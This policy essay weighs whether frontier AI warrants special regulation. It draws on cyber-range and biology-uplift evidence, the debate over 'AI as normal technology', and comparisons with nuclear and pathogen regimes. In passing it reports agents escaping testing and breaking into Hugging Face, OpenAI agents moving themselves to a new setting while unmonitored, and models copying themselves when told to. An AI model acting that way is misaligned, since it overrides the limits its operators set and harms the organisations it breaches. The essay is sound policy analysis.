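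Limits also have to keep up with progress. The Consensus gives no formula, but suppose that risk is proportional to autonomy × generality × intelligence. Halving an agent's autonomy then halves the risk. If the next model is half as general again and half as intelligent again, the risk becomes

0.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 1.125

times what it was at the start. The developer has kept the limit in place, and the risk is higher than before.

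On this account, the case for special scrutiny covers only some AI. A robotic mower can cut a child's foot, but its maker can foresee that and test for it, just as the maker of an ordinary mower does. Giving the robotic mower special scrutiny just because it contains AI would be arbitrary, so the certification objection applies to it. The objection is much weaker for frontier agents, which increasingly combine all three properties.

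People also combine the three properties, so the combination distinguishes frontier agents from other machines but not from people. Distinguishing them from people requires other differences, such as that agents can be copied, or that the conditions that keep people in check are weaker for agents.

### How general competence amplifies other hazards

Hacking and biological weapons were hazards long before AI, but AI can amplify them by supplying skills that a malicious person lacks. Suppose a project has five steps and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each one, so the chance of finishing is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If a model's advice raises the chance at every step to 60%, the chance of finishing rises to about 8%. But if the advice helps with only four steps and the fifth is impossible for a novice, the chance of finishing is zero with or without the advice. How much AI amplifies a hazard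 therefore depends on which steps are hardest and whether a model can help with them.

The evidence is stronger for hacking than for biology. AISI tests models on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and finished a second range that no model had solved before in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first range in 3 of 10 attempts.

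These abilities spread quickly to models that anyone can download. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI found downloadable models were four to five months behind the best closed ones on a set of 70 shorter tasks, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. The gap was wider on the ranges.

The ranges test what a model can do alone, not how much it helps a person, but a person needs almost no expertise if the model can finish the attack alone. The main limitation is that the simulated networks are small and have no defenders, and the model starts with access to the network. AISI says the results don't show how these abilities would translate to real, defended systems. Agents have since broken into at least one real company, in the attack on Hugging Face. The same abilities also help defenders, who have told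 AISI of significant advances in finding weaknesses before attackers do.

### A biology trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on biology comes from a trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026). Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet and AI models (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each participant worked through tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks or told them which materials to use. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

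The three core tasks were to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus of a kind that scientists use in gene therapy. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance alone could easily produce a difference of this size.

Nine successes are too few to show that the models made no difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with AI help cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

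Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps Hong and colleagues tracked. They combined the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

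Novices gain much more on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On one test of virology troubleshooting, novices with AI scored 28%. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that human experts averaged 22% on parts of the same test, and that the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. The gap between novices with AI and models alone may partly reflect newer models, but it also suggests that novices don't get all the help a model could provide.

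A common explanation for the poor laboratory results is that participants lacked *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people gain only by doing experiments. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) read the participants' conversations with the models and concluded, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, that the models' frequent wrong advice was also an obstacle. Hong and colleagues had also noticed this, especially in the DNA task, where models frequently suggested the wrong sequences and materials.

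This matters because bad advice is easier to fix than poor manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues, in a joint analysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that 2026 models give more accurate advice. The trial used models from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with newer ones. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a test of 100 routine laboratory tasks, on which GPT-6 Astra did better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the developer's own test of how well its models interpret experimental data, and it doesn't show whether a novice could do the experiment.

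Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that lab inexperience is a weak protection because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this, since most of the AI group learned to grow cells. But it also gives some reason for doubt, because about 94% of all participants failed to finish the core tasks despite having a well-equipped laboratory and eight weeks. It is fair to conclude that mid-2025 models did not help novices much in the laboratory, and that nobody has measured how much today's models help.

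### Electricity and computing

A critic of special concern about AI can point out that earlier technologies were general too. In 1890, nobody could have listed everything people would go on to do with electricity. It caused fires, shocks and deaths, and society dealt with these harms one use at a time, without having to certify electricity itself. Wiring rules reduced house fires, appliance standards reduced shocks, and hospital and railway engineers wrote their own rules.

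Computing followed much the same pattern. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine with faulty software, gave six cancer patients massive overdoses. Regulators paid closer attention to software in medical devices, but nobody concluded that word processors needed the same checks. If people managed two technologies with endless uses this way, the inability to list every use of AI is neither new nor a good reason for alarm. The Singapore Consensus itself compares AI's spread through most industries to that of electricity and the internet.

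This is the strongest argument that generality doesn't set AI apart, but the history only partly supports it, because some harms from computing did need an institution that worked across sectors. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disabled thousands of computers at universities, laboratories and military sites within about a day. No single sector was responsible for the problem, and the American government funded a team at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to such attacks.

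The main reply is that electricity and computing didn't supply the competence needed to misuse them. Electricity can power a burglar's drill, but the burglar still has to know where to drill. A computer will run an attack program, but somebody has to write it first. An AI model can write the program, explain it and suggest what to do when it fails.

Critics can answer that computers have supplied this kind of competence for decades. In February 2000 a 15-year-old Canadian, Michael Calce, knocked the websites of Yahoo, Amazon and CNN offline, largely with tools that other people had written. Millions of people have used search engines and online videos to learn skills that used to take an apprenticeship. In the biology trial, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

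Earlier technologies also gave people skills they lacked, but a capable AI model can look at a new obstacle and try something else. Calce's tools could do only what their programmers had built them to do, so if a target had blocked them, a 15-year-old without the programmers' knowledge would have been stuck. On the cyber ranges, models worked around obstacles through 32 steps, which is good evidence of a real difference in hacking. In biology the difference was small in 2025. The reply therefore succeeds for some hazards and not yet for others, depending on how well models perform.

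### Whether safety belongs to the model or its setting

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, March 2024) that asking whether a model is safe is usually the wrong question. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a deadline is close and that the details are in the attached file. That text isn't malicious, and the harm is in the file, which the model isn't given. A model would therefore have to refuse to write any emails to be sure of refusing every phishing email.

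They make the same point about biology, where most questions a bioterrorist would ask are also ordinary questions about biotechnology. They compare the search for a model that nobody can misuse to "trying to make a computer that can’t be used for bad things". They want most defences to be outside the model, such as email scanners that block harmful links whoever wrote the message. They allow a few exceptions, including sexual images of children, which are harmful in any setting. They say their argument is mainly about misuse and applies less to accidents.

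If this argument is right, a regulator should ask whether a model is safe in a particular setting, such as a hospital or a bank, rather than try to list every harm it could cause. Nobody can finish the full list, and the list for a single setting is much shorter. This is good advice for hospitals and banks, and the phishing example is convincing.

However, this conclusion is too broad. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some precautions make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place where people use it, and that blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful. Arsenic is more dangerous than salt, even though whether either one poisons someone depends on the dose and on who swallows it. Similarly, the model limits how much harm its hacking ability can do, although the setting determines whether it does any.

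The argument also fits chatbots better than agents. A chatbot that drafts one email has no access to the harmful file, but an agent that runs the whole fraud has to create or fetch that file, so it has much of the context that the chatbot lacks. An agent may also move itself to a different setting, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Assessing an agent in one setting is of limited use if the agent can move to another.

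Narayanan and Kapoor recommend judging a model's release by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with other models and tools. They and their colleagues found that downloadable models added little risk in automated searches for software weaknesses but substantial risk in the creation of intimate images without consent. This method avoids blaming developers for dangers that search engines already pose, and it compares AI fairly with other technologies.

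Ziosi and colleagues warn that judging a model by how much risk it adds to a baseline can hide a gradual rise in risk, because developers choose different baselines and often compare a new model with their own previous one or a competitor's. Suppose developers accept a 20% increase in risk, and every new model is 20% riskier than the last. After ten releases the risk is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times what it was, although every release stayed within the accepted limit. Measuring every model against one fixed baseline, such as what a novice could do with a search engine in 2022, would make the increase visible.

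## Nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and their separate regimes

Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens are the hardest test of the claim that AI is distinct, because each has some of the properties that people cite to set AI apart. Nuclear weapons have threatened whole societies, and so might engineered pathogens, which are germs altered to spread more easily or do more harm.

| Property | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens | Frontier AI |
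|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest plausible harm | Hundreds of millions of direct deaths; extinction is disputed | A pandemic deadlier than any in nature; extinction is disputed | Disputed, from major cyberattacks to extinction |
| Self-copying | None | Yes, inside living hosts | Operators copy it easily; copying itself without help is disputed |
| Pursuit of goals | None | None, though they evolve | Yes, within a task; lasting goals are disputed |
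| Range of harms | Narrow: blast, fire, radiation and smoke | Narrow: disease | Wide; how much of it is new is disputed |
| Civilian benefit | Almost none; the value of deterrence is disputed | Some; the value of the riskiest research is disputed | Help with a wide range of everyday and skilled work |
| Demonstrated mass casualties | Yes, in 1945 | None confirmed; one case is disputed | None; responsibility for some individual deaths is disputed |

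### The disputed entries

Willis and colleagues write that a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly, and that the ecological damage could cause extinction. The main dispute is about how much soot from burning cities would reach the upper atmosphere, where enough of it would block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people. But in 2018 a team at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, simulated a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that far less soot would reach the upper atmosphere than earlier studies had assumed.

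Researchers can engineer pathogens from natural ones that are already deadly. The influenza of 1918 killed around 50 million people without any engineering. H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, and in 2011 two laboratories altered it so that it spread through the air between ferrets. In one of the experiments, none of the ferrets infected through the air died, so a pathogen may become less deadly as it gains the ability to spread. A pandemic might also never reach some remote islands, which is one reason to doubt that it could cause extinction. Willis and colleagues find strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase but little evidence for judging the risk from an engineered one.

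They find even less for AI, where there is little data or rigorous modelling. In the worst outcomes they list, AI makes other catastrophes more likely, destabilises governments and infrastructure, or leaves humans without control of their future. People who doubt that AI will ever greatly exceed human abilities would accept some of the first two but reject the third.

A virus gets everything it needs to copy itself from the people it infects. If each of them infects two others every five days, a single case leads to about a million new ones in the twentieth round, after 100 days (2²⁰ ≈ 1.05 million). An AI model can copy itself only onto suitable computers, which belong to somebody, so the number of copies can't exceed what those computers can run. Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported in 2024 that two downloadable models, given tools and told to copy themselves, succeeded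 in 50% and 90% of trials. The models already had access to their own files and to a machine that could run them, so the trials didn't test the hardest part, which is getting and keeping access to other people's computers.

AI's pursuit of goals within a task is now well documented, as in the attack on Hugging Face, but no one has shown that a model keeps a goal of its own across unrelated tasks. The dispute over AI's range of harms is partly about how to count them. If a terrorist uses a model to make a pathogen, the resulting deaths could be counted under both pathogens and AI. A critic can then argue that AI's range of harms is wide only because it includes harms from other hazards, which already have their own regulators. This argument works for biology but much less well for loss of control, which no existing regulator is responsible for.

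Nuclear explosives have had a few civilian uses. The Soviet Union set off more than 100 for jobs such as putting out fires at gas wells, but no country does this now. Supporters of deterrence argue that nuclear weapons have prevented another world war, which nobody can confirm without knowing what would have happened otherwise. Altered viruses are more clearly useful, because doctors use them in vaccines and gene therapy. People disagree about research that makes dangerous germs more dangerous. Supporters say it helps predict pandemics, and critics say it has produced little that justifies the risk. The US government stopped funding some of this research from 2014 to 2017 while it reviewed the question.

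The atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of 1945. No engineered pathogen has a comparable confirmed death toll. The origin of the virus behind COVID-19 remains unsettled, and some people believe it came from a laboratory, but most US intelligence agencies have judged that it was not engineered. Families have sued AI chatbot companies over suicides that followed long conversations with their products, but even if the courts hold the companies responsible, these are individual tragedies rather than mass casualties.

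### What the comparison leaves of the three properties

Nuclear weapons can't act autonomously or copy themselves, yet they are among the most dangerous things people have made. A hazard therefore doesn't need the properties that distinguish AI to deserve special attention. Pathogens can multiply and adapt without having goals. Frontier AI combines more of these properties than either nuclear weapons or pathogens, since people can copy it, it pursues goals and it can do many kinds of work.

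The first row of the table matters more than the three below it, because the properties in those three rows only make a harm larger or harder to stop. A million copies of a harmless program, for example, are still harmless. Counting entries is therefore a poor way to rank the three hazards. For AI, the first row is also the most disputed.

Critics also object that nuclear weapons are a poor model for AI. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, accept that the weapons involve centralised control, clear physical limits and sudden, distinct catastrophes, none of which need apply to AI. They instead compare AI with civilian nuclear power, and an AI takeover with a reactor meltdown. Power stations are a closer match in one respect, because their operators want to make a useful product and cause harm by accident. But *Catastrophic Liability* acknowledges that the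 sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem unclear by comparison.

### Two readings of the missing deaths

Sceptics treat the lack of mass casualties from AI as evidence against singling it out. They would give the most weight to the last row of the table, because it records actual harm, while the other rows mostly list features that might lead to harm. Hundreds of millions of people use frontier AI every week, and the worst incidents have been computer break-ins that killed no one. Most of the nuclear regime, by contrast, came after the destruction of two cities.

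People who worry about AI reply that nuclear weapons had no death toll either until 6 August 1945. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated in a memorandum for the British government that a bomb containing five kilograms of uranium-235 could explode with the force of several thousand tons of dynamite. They also warned that its radiation would go on killing people after the explosion. Their estimate of the uranium needed was far too low, but they were right that a bomb could work. If the government had waited for deaths before taking the warning seriously, it would have waited more than five years.

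The sceptic can reasonably reply that Frisch and Peierls could calculate the energy of the explosion from established physics, while no comparable theory predicts what a more capable AI would do. Predictions of disaster from new inventions are also common and most have failed, so someone who cites the memorandum has picked a warning that came true.

Society doesn't wait for a death toll before guarding against other hazards. Neither an asteroid nor an engineered pathogen has caused a confirmed mass killing in recorded history, but few people think governments should stop watching for asteroids or guarding against engineered pathogens. Craters from past impacts and natural pandemics that killed millions are evidence that the mechanisms work. It is therefore fairer to require a demonstrated mechanism for AI than a death toll. The incidents of July 2026 demonstrated part of one, but nothing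 close to harm on the scale of a pandemic.

### What the other regimes inspect

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors and their operators, and keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power station. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to bombs, under a system known as *safeguards*. Its inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements, seal containers and review camera footage. They can work this way because the dangerous material is physical and the amount needed for a bomb is known. For plutonium, 8 kilograms counts as roughly enough. Neither body has authority over the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads.

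Nuclear law also makes operators liable for harm that third parties cause if the operator's security was inadequate, according to Kierans and colleagues. Since 1957, American law has capped an operator's liability for an accident at the most insurance the industry can obtain. This helps victims get money quickly, but the damage from a very large accident could far exceed the cap.

American laboratories must register with the Federal Select Agent Program before they hold any of about 60 listed germs and toxins, such as the Ebola virus. The programme inspects the laboratories, and the FBI checks the background of everyone with access. The World Health Organization inspects the two laboratories authorised to keep live smallpox virus, one in the United States and one in Russia. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspectors.

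Planetary defence has nothing to license. NASA's planetary defence office, set up in 2016, finds asteroids and comets that come near the Earth and calculates their paths. Two international groups, set up on the United Nations' recommendation, share warnings and plan possible missions. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid orbiting a larger one, which shortened the orbit by about 33 minutes.

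Governments therefore normally give separate attention to hazards that could cause a catastrophe. This answers part of the certification objection, because a government that creates a separate institution for AI is treating it like other such hazards. A critic can still deny that AI is one of them. The precedents are also little help in deciding what powers an AI institution should have, since the existing bodies range from one that can close a reactor to one that can only watch the sky.

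A dedicated regulator can also fail. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found nuclear governance in Japan before the 2011 Fukushima accident had encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Formal procedures continued while serious safety problems persisted.

### Whether AI is neglected

One argument for giving AI more attention is that it has received so little. Early work on a problem often prevents more harm than later work because it can fix the easiest faults. If AI safety has far fewer people and less money than work on comparable hazards, an extra pound should do more good there. The official figures give some support to the claim that AI safety receives less.

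| Body | Resources | Year and source |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About $995 million and 2,900 staff | Fiscal 2025, the NRC's budget request |
| IAEA safeguards | About €150 million | 2022, the IAEA's regular budget |
| NASA planetary defence | About $251 million | Fiscal 2024, NASA's budget request |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million | 2025, the institute's own yearly figure |
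| US AI Safety Institute, since renamed | Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2024, Congress's spending agreement |

The British institute is the best funded of the government AI bodies in the table, but its funding is less than a tenth of what the NRC requested. The European Union's position looks weaker still. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 staff.

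These totals depend heavily on what they include. Licence holders' fees provide most of the NRC's budget, which covers the supervision of more than 90 working reactors. The AI figures leave out AI companies' own safety teams and the charities that fund research. They also go out of date quickly, because no government had an AI safety institute before 2023, whereas the NRC opened in 1975.

Costs also differ for reasons unrelated to risk. About $210 million of NASA's $251 million was for one space telescope. Testing an AI model requires skilled people and computing time, but no equipment in orbit.

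Setting budgets in proportion to risk would give strange results. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction was 95 times as high for AI as for asteroids, supervolcanoes and similar hazards. On that basis, AI would need 95 times NASA's request, or about $24 billion a year, and hardly anyone could say how a government institute should spend that much. The rule also works only if existing budgets are right. Some critics of the NRC think it regulates too strictly and so keeps dirtier power stations in business, and if they are correct, its budget is a bad one to match.

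Neglect isn't unique to AI either. Ord observed in *The Precipice* that the office supporting the Biological Weapons Convention had four employees and a yearly budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. If low spending alone determined where additional money should go, it should go to that office.

Priority depends on how much harm the next pound would prevent, which is the quantity −R′(e) from the earlier comparison of size and priority. A thirty-seventh evaluator in Brussels would plausibly prevent more harm than one more employee at the NRC, given how many models the EU's team has to cover. But no one has measured this, and a new evaluator achieves little if nobody knows which tests predict dangerous behaviour. The budgets are a reason to look for useful work on AI safety, and whether to fund that work depends on what people find.

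### Rules for frontier AI in December 2026

A nuclear reactor's operator must get a licence before starting it, but neither the EU nor the United States requires a developer to get one before training a frontier model. The EU comes closest to having a regulator with real power. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. Kierans and colleagues explain that the Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, regardless of its use. Most of the Act's other strict rules depend on what a system is used for, such as choosing job applicants.

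The EU's duties on general-purpose AI models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

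In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations. The requests raised doubts about whether the Act applies to a model still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official answered that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December, or possibly January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies.

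The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a July 2026 law also delayed the EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, until December 2027, and its rules for AI in products such as medical devices until August 2028. The delay doesn't affect the rules for frontier models.

In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic risk they find in their internal use of a model. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) notes that the governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before.

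Two more states follow on 1 January 2027 or soon after. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* compares the rules:

| State | In force | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Notable addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | 15 days | Protection for whistleblowers |
| New York | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Registration with a new state office |
| Illinois | Start of 2027 | Similar duty to report | Independent safety audits |

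Under New York's RAISE Act, the fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, which is small for a company that sells a frontier model. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the law's threshold is 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the EU's, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

For AI, the federal government relies on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: technical controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord isn't a law and doesn't name a common auditor or a single method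 of testing. Two companies could therefore pass their audits without meeting the same standard. The accord says its measures might later become law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. The vice president and the treasury secretary are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The force has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

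Congress may replace some of these arrangements. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from June 2026, would require independent audits and incident reports. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That power would be much closer to the NRC's power to shut a reactor than any power over AI in current American law. A rival bill would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public.

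The new rules could also weaken state rules. The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws through an executive order, a proposed framework and an agency statement, but Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of these is a statute. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that one of the FRONTIER Act's two authors is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive, but the other has not agreed to the changes. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but without the two-thirds majorities needed to override a Trump veto.

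## Whether AI needs rules of its own

A person can accept that AI is an unusual hazard and still oppose special rules for it, because ordinary law and better general defences might deal with it well enough. Arson differs from lightning because an arsonist chooses a target, may come back and fears the police, yet the same sprinklers and fire brigades put out both kinds of fire. A person can also consider AI an ordinary hazard and still support special rules for it, since even lifts, an unremarkable technology, have safety rules of their own.

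### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the fullest case for governing AI by ordinary means. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, argues that AI is a tool whose effects depend on how people and institutions adopt it, and that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. It also counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

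They expect those effects to take decades. After a laboratory invents a new method, companies have to build products on it, and customers have to change how they work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool, which relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, had seemed accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in use.

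However, slow adoption gives little protection against misuse. A fraudster can start using AI immediately, without the years a bank may need to rebuild its procedures around it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new ability.

Their second claim is that people can control AI even though its capabilities may keep growing indefinitely. They distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People can limit an AI system's power by giving it only the access a task requires, recording what it does and having it stop automatically when it crosses a set limit. Companies have a commercial reason to do this. If a robot stole paperclips from a shop because it was told to fetch them quickly, its owner would switch it off long before trusting it with anything important. On this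 view, people have to keep choosing to maintain control. They can also choose badly, as OpenAI did when it left its agents unmonitored in July 2026.

The main policy in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is to favor *resilience*, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, over *nonproliferation*, restricting who can obtain a dangerous capability. The email scanners they recommend as a defense against phishing are one form of resilience. Nonproliferation leaves a few companies supplying everyone, so one flaw can reach every product built on their models. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that publishing models for anyone to download helps defenders if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence much harder to contain. They recommend promoting openness cautiously and being ready to change course.

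### Rebuttals

People who call AI normal may mean that its effects will arrive slowly, that it behaves in understandable ways, or that governments can handle it through their usual procedures. Critics have mostly disputed the first two claims.

In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that the dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything a person can do, and do it better. If it will, slow adoption only delays the upheaval. A developer who wants to automate a task can pay people to record themselves doing it and train the next model on the recordings, so theahura thinks sceptics should now have to name the tasks that AI can't learn.

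Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of what workers know is unwritten and that an AI can't learn a dangerous job by making mistakes at it, which is why driverless cars took two decades. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, points out that teenagers learn to drive within hours because people learn from very little data. An AI that learned as efficiently might not need decades. One reader agreed with the overall case but doubted this example. The reader had taught adults to ride motorcycles and seen how naturally they picked up movements that are hard to explain. Perhaps learners already have many abilities that a machine would have to acquire.

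A sympathetic critic in Prospect worries more about behaviour, because calling AI "normal" suggests that people understand how it behaves. For about a day in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other things. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions, so a person caused the failure, but changing a setting in ordinary software such as a spreadsheet doesn't make it produce unprompted political claims.

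Some rebuttals of the view that AI is a normal technology don't reject its policy conclusions. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls the idea that AI is merely a new tool "deeply wrong", but says the policy conclusions may be correct anyway, because slowing down one's own defences would be a mistake if adversaries are using an abnormal technology to improve their attacks. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* objects mainly to the word "normal", arguing that the future this view predicts, in which machines do more and more of people's work, would itself be highly abnormal.

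Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Predicting Long-Term Technological Change*, find that disputes over whether human-level AI would transform society are hard to settle because they are mostly philosophical disagreements about how technology changes the world, rather than about the technology itself. If so, governments can't wait for the two sides to agree before deciding on rules.

### Thompson and the case for extraordinary measures

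The American journalist Derek Thompson agrees with much of the normal-technology view. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) calls the original essay one of the wisest pieces of writing about AI. He notes that three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, American economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and pay for radiologists were still rising.

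He doubts that this will last. If AI systems learn to build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones, AI will improve itself as no technology has before. Cars changed the world, he writes, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". The first country to reach that point might gain a lasting advantage over its rivals.

Thompson's other reason is that AI has *emergent* capabilities, which appear during training without anyone planning them and may be unknown even to the developer. A month earlier, Thompson (2026) had written about Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model from the public because of the model's hacking ability. He thinks such capabilities make AI abnormal enough to justify "extraordinary" regulations that stop companies from selling products too dangerous for the public.

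Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in a 2025 guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that surprises are common with powerful technologies. Few people expected chatbots to become companions or to harm users by flattering them, while the election manipulation that many people predicted has not materialised. But these are surprises about how society reacts to a technology. Henry Ford knew how fast his cars could go, even though he didn't foresee the modern suburb. A developer that learns what its model can do only by testing it, and may miss something, knows less about its product than Ford did. The guide therefore doesn't fully answer Thompson.

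The direct reply came in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026. Thompson had not defined "extraordinary", so Narayanan and Kapoor proposed three marks of such an intervention:

1. *Precaution*: it restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, before anyone has demonstrated the harm.
2. *Burden on others*: it limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a toolmaker whose product a criminal might use.
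3. *Bypassing normal process*: it relies on emergency powers or executive orders instead of the procedures that hold governments to account.

The more of the three marks an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. Possible rules for AI vary widely in how many they have.

| Possible rule | Precaution | Burden on others | Bypasses normal process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law making companies pay for damage their agents do | No | No | No |
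| Law requiring reports of serious incidents | No | No | No |
| Law banning downloadable frontier models | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Emergency order blocking a model's release | Mostly | Yes | Yes |

All four rules could be specific to AI, but only the last two are extraordinary. A government can therefore give AI rules of its own and still meet Narayanan and Kapoor's standard.

The marks help sort rules, but they don't always count heavily against a rule. Ordinary law often burdens suppliers who have done nothing wrong. British shops, for example, have to check a member of the public's licence before selling certain chemicals that can be made into explosives. The 2025 essay objects to precaution because it thinks a liberal state shouldn't restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But releasing a dangerous model also imposes a risk that other people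 could reasonably reject. Victims of most products can sue afterwards, and the objection to precaution is much stronger for harms that a court can put right.

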